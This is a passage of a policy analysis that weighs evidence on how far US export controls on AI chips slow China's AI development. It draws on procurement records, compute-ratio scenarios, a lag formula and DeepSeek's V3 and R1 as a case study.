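Miller judges the controls by three measures: China's chipmaking, the quality of its models, and its share of the foreign market for AI infrastructure, meaning the chips and servers in data centres. China did worst on the third, relative to its ambitions as a technology exporter. In July 2025 Miller knew of only one announced deal to deploy Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. At the 910C's peak speed, those chips would have been about 2,300 H100 equivalents.

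Chinese chips' share of foreign markets is a reasonable measure of China's influence, since Washington would find it harder to pressure countries that depend on Chinese hardware. Large data centre deals are also fairly easy to observe. But foreign market share is a poor measure of how severe China's chip shortage is. Huawei has little reason to export chips while Chinese customers are waiting for them, so its foreign share could stay near zero whether it was meeting 30% or 90% of demand at home. Nvidia's better chips and software would also win many foreign customers without any controls. And a data centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips can run Chinese open models, a form of Chinese influence that hardware market share does not measure.

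Supporters of chip sales use a similar measure to reach the opposite conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share." Miller treats a low Chinese share abroad as a success of the controls, whereas Krishnan thinks the way to win is to sell American chips more widely. The article objects that hardware sales won't secure loyalty to American software. If that objection is correct, a larger share for Nvidia would be weak evidence of which country's AI people use.

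### What procurement records show

Chinese universities, research institutes and military units publish notices of some of their purchases so that suppliers can bid. A notice usually names the buyer and the product, and may include the quantity, price, supplier and purpose. Tenders invite bids and award notices name the winner, but neither proves that the goods arrived.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers records from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips worth $1.7 million, often as part of large orders for many products. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

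Those ties vary in strength, and C4ADS describes Peking University's as indirect. The purposes listed in C4ADS's examples are civilian, including a medical AI platform and the remote control of a container terminal. The terminal example, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that had not yet led to a contract. Buyers could be concealing military work, but the records don't show that they are.

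The purchases are tiny compared with the more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that Reuters found using restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade records, but such records usually don't show who ended up using the chips. Adding the $13.4 million to the $1.7 million of purchases could count some chips twice, because a university may have bought chips that arrived in one of the shipments.

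WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) looks more directly at the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a chip model, and the A100 appears in 177 of them, more than any other chip. The Wire China, a business news site, points out that the records don't indicate whether controlled chips reached the military, so they don't fully support the title. Some of the A100 records may also date from before the October 2022 controls.

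The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. That is 32 times the value of all the chips in the C4ADS sample. A study that misses a few contracts of this size could badly underestimate military demand.

### A small and selective sample

Researchers have to search many documents to find a few relevant ones. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and identified 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. In 2024, C4ADS found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips in over 100,000 documents. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) may buy few chips directly, but CSET found that it often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which obtain the chips themselves.

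Published tenders are also unrepresentative. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests include systems for finding American ships, producing deepfakes and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. But the PLA published them largely to attract companies that hadn't worked with it before, and most budgets were small. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and classified projects are missing. Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by military task, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks.

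A detailed procurement record can still omit important facts. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found an order for Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards and small desktop AI computers that listed the quantity only as "one batch". The $22,000 price means there can't have been many. The record also doesn't show whether the cards were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China. An award to a company that sells Nvidia chips is even weaker evidence. The Wire China found 23 Nvidia partners that had won bids from blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022, but one of them said none of its deals with military buyers had included Nvidia products.

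A count of chip purchases can miss rentals. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October 2026. In January its cybersecurity school had spent almost the same amount on two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each. If each contract covered one server, the 16 rented chips provided as much computing time in seven months as the two purchased chips would in nearly five years.

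### Why a few chips may be enough

Small orders can matter. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research using a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Alibaba model. At 8 bits per parameter, the DeepSeek model fits in a single H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could have run many copies at once or adapted the model to its own data.

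Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* that a server with eight H200s is far too small to train a frontier model, but enough to adapt an open Chinese model for cyber operations or developing autonomous weapons. Nvidia replied that it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China has plenty of its own chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees, arguing that the PLA asks for Nvidia chips because they are better and Huawei makes too few alternatives.

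Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down these orders, but critics of its sales also face a difficulty, because export controls are less likely to prevent a military task that needs few chips. No border regime can reliably keep out a few dozen chips. The controls are more likely to limit military work that needs thousands, such as very large simulations, but public tenders may reveal little about such projects.

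The controls can also affect the armed forces through civilian labs. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including one for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. If a chip shortage delays those labs' next models, the PLA will have to wait for them too. But an army that takes years to introduce a new system may lose little by using a model several months older. McFaul and Bresnick also say their documents can't show the scale on which the PLA uses American chips.

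A purchase doesn't show what the buyer gained from it. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s went to its management school, and even a confirmed delivery to a missile laboratory wouldn't show that the laboratory's missiles had improved. Procurement records could be more useful for measuring how much the controls hinder buyers. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages after the controls. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $65,000 per H200, more than twice the price Epoch AI uses for chips of that generation, although the payment may have covered other equipment. Researchers could compare how often tenders for Nvidia chips failed, and what successful buyers paid, before and after each new rule. More failures and higher prices would be good evidence that the controls were making military research slower or more expensive, provided that buyers hadn't moved their successful orders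 out of public view.

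## Separating the effect of the controls from other causes

Chip counts, benchmarks and procurement records can show that China is behind the United States, but not how much of the gap the controls cause. Ideally, analysts would compare China with a similar country that could buy chips freely. No such country exists, so they rely on scenarios, simple models and the timing of particular rules.

### One country and no control group

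The United States is a poor comparison because the controls affect it too. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that Nvidia has been unable to meet demand since 2022, so the chips it couldn't sell in China went to other customers, mostly American. Suppose that without the controls, American companies would buy 60 chips and Chinese companies 20. If the controls send those 20 to American buyers instead, the gap grows by 40 chips, from 40 to 80, although China has lost only 20.

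A before-and-after comparison measures a rule together with companies' responses to it. According to CSIS, American officials thought in 2022 that Nvidia would need several years to develop a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia blew electrical fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips, and sold them as A800s. Chinese companies later turned to smuggling, foreign data centres and Huawei. The comparison is the right way to judge the policy as it was carried out, but it can't show what the same rule would do with better enforcement.

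Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. IFP estimates that labs have used each generation of AI chips for frontier training for about four years, so a large stockpile can hide much of a rule's effect for years. Advance notice lets companies stockpile more. Bloomberg reported the US plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in August 2024, four months before the rule, which gave Huawei time to stock up. Huawei's output in early 2025 would therefore have shown little sign of the restriction.

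### Other causes of the gap

Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, but the controls can hardly explain the lead OpenAI had when it released the model. The first controls were only five months old then, and Chinese companies could still buy A800s and H800s. The controls may have slowed Chinese labs' later efforts to catch up.

The effect of the controls is harder to separate from that of investment. CSIS says that leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls. By 2025, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a year, nearly 50% more than in 2024. The controls may have caused part of the spending gap, since Tencent blamed its low spending in 2025 on a lack of chips. If so, comparing only labs with similar budgets, to keep differences in spending from distorting the result, would remove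 part of the controls' effect. But the controls don't explain the whole gap, because American companies also have larger profits and easier access to capital.

Revenue also makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from other causes. OpenAI had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and paying customers help finance more chips. A Chinese lab without enough chips to serve its users earns less and can afford fewer chips. The controls may cause the first shortage, but later ones also depend on how much customers will pay and how patient investors are.

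Talent and electricity probably work in China's favour. IFP notes that China produces more science and engineering doctorates than the United States and has several times as much generating capacity. If these advantages matter a lot, the controls may be holding China back by more than the observed gap suggests. CSIS thinks it "entirely possible" that China would be ahead without the controls. That seems doubtful, because Chinese companies could freely buy the best chips until October 2022, yet it was OpenAI that launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 within the next six months.

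Distillation, by contrast, makes the controls look weaker than they are. CSIS considers the evidence that DeepSeek used distillation quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often answered that they were ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than CSIS suggests, since a model could also learn to say this from the many ChatGPT answers posted online. Researchers also share know-how in conversation. The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met OpenAI employees in San Francisco in mid-2024. Knowing which research ideas have failed can save a lab a lot of compute. If such help saved Chinese labs four months and the controls delayed them by four, the measured lag would be the same as with neither.

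Beijing's own import block also limits China's chip supply. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 in 2025 and kept out most H200s in 2026. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China in which one camp wants to buy the best American chips, arguing that Chinese AI will otherwise fall further behind. IFP's scenarios help to show that the outcome of that debate can change China's supply by more than many American rules do.

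### Testing the Institute for Progress scenarios

IFP compared the compute that the United States and China would get from chips made in 2026. Its first model, from October 2025, assumes that American designers produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese ones 167,000. The Chinese figure is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, plus 50% for smaller companies. American buyers get three-quarters of the American chips and partner countries get the rest:

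6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 = 31

In December 2025, IFP replaced its estimate of a 31-fold American advantage with a range of 21 to 49. The B300 is worth about 3.8 H100s if its fast 4-bit arithmetic counts, but only 2.5 in 8-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit speeds lowers the advantage by a third, to 21. For the upper figure, IFP assumed that 70% of American compute can use 4-bit arithmetic and tripled the value of that share, which multiplies the American total by 2.4 and gives about 49. IFP knew of no frontier lab using 4-bit speeds in training, so 21 was the better estimate for training at the time.

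IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the US advantage in AI compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, although the body of its report gives 1.3 as the lower end. Much of this range comes from assumptions about Chinese demand. In the lowest case, China has the budget to buy 26% of Nvidia's planned output, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. IFP then deducts 30% because the H200 offers less compute for the money than the newest chips. By a rough calculation, that leaves about 2 million H200s.

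*Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by early 2026. At $25,000 each, 2 million would cost $50 billion, the same as Jensen Huang's figure for Nvidia's potential sales in China in 2025. But customers often order more than they need during a shortage, and both Huang and IFP have reasons to prefer a high estimate. In IFP's case, a high estimate makes H200 exports look more dangerous.

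IFP's middle case, with 45% of Nvidia's output, is harder to believe. It implies buying about 3.5 million H200s for around $86 billion, more than three times Tencent's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026.

Washington placed restrictions on the sales it approved. The table applies IFP's production figures to different numbers of H200s, using 8-bit arithmetic and assuming no smuggling. On those assumptions, American buyers get 13.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

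| H200s reaching China | China's new compute, H100e | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 million | 21 times |
| 100,000 | 0.73 million | 18 times |
| 1 million, about the US cap | 1.63 million | 8 times |
| 2 million, about the reported orders | 2.63 million | 5 times |

If Washington would allow China to buy a million H200s but Beijing lets in only 100,000, Beijing's import block raises the American advantage from eightfold to 18-fold.

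The table also assumes that Nvidia can make H200s for China without making fewer chips for Americans. This may be wrong, because the H200 uses the same type of memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and similar packaging. IFP's October model covers a proposed Blackwell chip for China called the B30A. In that model, if Chinese demand is low, the United States gets 4.0 times as much compute as China if factories can expand and 3.3 times as much if they can't. If Chinese demand is very high, the United States gets 1.6 times as much as China if factories can expand, but China gets 1.1 times as much as the United States if they can't. According to a later IFP report, agencies must refuse exports that would divert chips from American customers, so the scenarios with fixed supply describe sales that the government is supposed to block.

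Smuggling matters more. IFP's range of 21 to 49 assumes no smuggling, but its H200 scenarios include some smuggled Blackwells, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of legal sales. IFP's October model assumes that smugglers take 4% of American output, the share it calculated for 2024. In 2026 that would be about 700,000 H100e, which is high but not absurd compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Adding that amount to the first row of the table would reduce the American advantage from 21 to about 10 before any legal H200 reached China.

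IFP's production forecasts now look low for both countries, but this hardly changes the ratio. With Epoch AI's higher figure for Nvidia and a matching estimate for all Chinese makers, the advantage without exports or smuggling is still between 20 and 25. The scenarios also cover only one year's new chips and exclude the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so 21 is not the ratio of the compute available to the two countries' labs.

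### Turning a compute shortfall into a delay

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. They could still delay it, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of the length. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year in both countries, and China always has a fixed fraction of the American amount. China reaches today's American level once growth has made up the shortfall:

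lag in years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute)

With a tenfold shortfall and 24-fold annual growth, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 3.18 = 0.72 years, or about nine months. With sixfold growth, it is about 15 months. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of China's actual delay.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, the combined gain is 24-fold. CSIS cites Epoch AI's figures of threefold for algorithms and 4.6-fold for compute, which give a combined gain of 13.8-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Even the lower end of that range, combined with fourfold growth in compute, gives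 a 64-fold gain.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Lag with a threefold shortfall | Lag with a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |
| 13.8-fold | 5.0 months | 10.5 months |
| 24-fold | 4.1 months | 8.7 months |
| 64-fold | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* disputed MIRI's estimate, arguing that it depends largely on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently. The reader argued that later models could easily match these with much less compute.

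An accurate estimate of China's lag would still include any delay from causes other than the controls. If China has a tenfold shortfall but would have had a threefold one without the controls because of lower investment, the controls account for only the difference between the two corresponding lags. At 24-fold annual growth, that is about four and a half months out of nearly nine.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises more basic doubts about the inputs. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training,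 but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later model's advantage must have come mostly from the second stage, in which a model learns by trial and error.

A training run of 10^26 operations is well within China's reach. About 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could finish one in three months. A tenfold national shortfall therefore doesn't mean that a Chinese lab's best model must use a tenth of the compute. However, Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting it.

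Kaplan's account, in which physical compute contributed less than people thought, does not necessarily support the sixfold figure and the longer lag. If models improved just as fast with less compute, algorithms must have improved by more than sixfold, and the total could still be 24-fold. Kaplan's data are clearer evidence about the shares of growth due to compute and algorithms than about the total.

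The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that effective compute grows at the same rate in both countries. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* finds that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A chip shortage could therefore slow China's algorithmic progress too. If American effective compute grew 24-fold a year and China's only 12-fold, the lag would increase by 2.6 months every year instead of staying constant. But Chinese labs can also copy American methods, which would speed up their progress.

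### DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a test case

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. After DeepSeek released R1 the following month, opponents of the controls cited the low figure as proof that restricting chips was futile. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had succeeded because the first rules still let it buy good chips.

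The figure itself is believable. About 1,900 H800s could do the work in 60 days, and CSIS reports that American researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. The industry analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of V3's techniques make up for the H800's slow links. DeepSeek would have had less reason to develop them for unrestricted H100s.

The 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 cover only the final training run, as DeepSeek made clear. They leave out earlier experiments, the extra training that produced R1 and the compute needed to serve users. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is about 290 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek estimated the final run cost, although the comparison isn't quite fair because servers last for years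 and can do other work. The 10,000 H800s alone could have completed the run in under 12 days.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that an effective rule in 2022 would have forced DeepSeek to use chips like the H20, which is 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than the H100. V3's final run would then have taken 18.7 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's reported 30,000 H20s could supply that in 26 days, if they worked together as efficiently as H800s. So a stricter rule might not have prevented the final run. It would have hurt the earlier research more, because every experiment would also have needed 6.7 times as many chip-hours.

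Critics such as the law professor Angela Zhang say that the controls drove DeepSeek to become more efficient. RAND replies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months for 12 years, and CSIS places DeepSeek's models on the existing trend. RAND also argues that if scarcity led to better research, startups with few chips would be ahead of the big labs. This counters the claim that scarcity helps research overall, but scarcity could still change what researchers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* reports that Chinese research placed relatively more emphasis on model compression and other ways to save compute after the 2022 controls, but it can't show that the controls caused this.

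Liang said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute to get the same results. CSIS attributes this gap to their use of H800s. At 24-fold annual growth, a gap of that size would delay the companies by 2.6 to 5.2 months. A 30% slowdown, the highest that industry experts estimated for the H800 in 2023, would delay them by only one month. Liang's figure therefore probably includes other disadvantages, such as less efficient training methods.

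DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are good evidence that a skilled lab could build a strong model with the chips that the 2022 rule allowed. They provide little evidence about the effect of the stricter rules that followed, because DeepSeek already had its H800s by then. One lab's success also doesn't show what Chinese developers would have achieved with unlimited access to H100s.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

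FDD (2025) rejects the claim that the controls created China's drive for its own chips, because Beijing was already funding its chip industry in 2014. China had also made considerable progress before October 2022. SMIC had been producing 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, and Huawei had planned to have TSMC make a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020.

These dates show that the October 2022 package didn't start the drive, but the controls could still have accelerated it. The later dates are weaker evidence than the 2014 funding because Washington was already restricting Chinese chipmakers by the time of those later dates. It had pressed the Netherlands to block a sale of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, and it cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Some of what China did before October 2022 may have been a response to these restrictions.

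Controls on chips give Chinese producers more customers, while controls on chipmaking tools limit what those producers can make. In AI Frontiers, Chris Miller estimates that without the tool controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, bought many more and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. That is plausible but far from certain, since owning the machines doesn't guarantee a high share of working chips.

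Miller's best evidence comes from older types of chip, which China could still buy the tools to make. Chinese producers became strong enough in that market to discourage Western companies from investing, even though no American chip bans protected them from competition. This suggests that access to tools matters more than a captive market. The comparison is imperfect because older chips are much easier to make.

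If the bans on chip sales help Huawei, selling China more American chips should slow Huawei down. IFP doubted this because Beijing could reserve part of the market for domestic chips anyway. Beijing's treatment of the H200 largely supports that view, although IFP wrongly expected Chinese import restrictions to be brief or limited. The episode weakens the argument that the controls backfire, because Huawei would have had a protected market even without them. It also weakens the argument that the controls deprive China of a lot of compute, because Beijing would have kept out some of the chips itself.

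The controls could help Huawei, perhaps most importantly by leading Chinese engineers to improve its software. CSIS worries about what would happen if DeepSeek's engineers, who are unusually good at programming Nvidia chips at a low level, worked on Huawei's software instead. IFP acknowledges that a complete ban on American chips could encourage this. But Google needed two to three years to get significant results when it moved its AI software from Nvidia's chips to its own, so any benefit to Huawei could take years to appear.

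### Two rules as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor while leaving others much the same. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 could have been a good one, because just three months later Washington promised to grant licences. If the requirement was holding back supply, sales should have fallen and then recovered. They fell, but Beijing's ban on purchases prevented a normal recovery.

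The lost chips were also too few to have a visible effect on Chinese models. Nvidia had been selling H20s equivalent to about 60,000 H100s a quarter, while China's official total in June 2025 was equivalent to 800,000. Losing one quarter's sales left China with about 7% less compute than it would otherwise have had. By the formula above, this delayed China by eight days at 24-fold growth or 15 days at sixfold. The measured lag between Chinese and American models often changes by months. Smugglers also made up for some of the loss. Since the H20 is best suited to inference, researchers should look for the effect in rental prices and limits on users instead of benchmark scores.

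The November 2026 rule on rented computing power could have a much larger effect. If rented chips make up a third of China's supply for frontier training, losing all of them would delay Chinese labs by an average of 1.5 months at 24-fold growth, or 2.7 months at sixfold. A lab that lost three-quarters of its training compute would be delayed by five to nine months. An insider's prediction of a roughly six-month delay for Moonshot's next flagship falls within that range. One lab can therefore suffer severe damage even when the national average delay is modest.

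Researchers can compare different kinds of work, as well as comparing labs that rent abroad with those that train in China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company such as ByteDance could keep renting chips to recommend videos but lose the ones it uses to train language models. If both kinds of work suffered equally, the cause would probably be something other than the rule.

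Analysts can also check whether many new contracts fall just below the threshold of 12 million TPP. If so, Chinese customers are probably splitting their orders to avoid the licence requirement. The rule makes splitting orders harder by adding up compute across linked data centres, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because existing rentals are still in their grace period and the rule should disrupt planned clusters first. The rule and stronger defences against distillation could also delay the same models. To separate the two causes, researchers need to record now how much computing power each lab rents, how much it relies on American models and when it planned its next releases. Malaysia may soon provide some of this data, because its trade minister has said data centres there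 will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.
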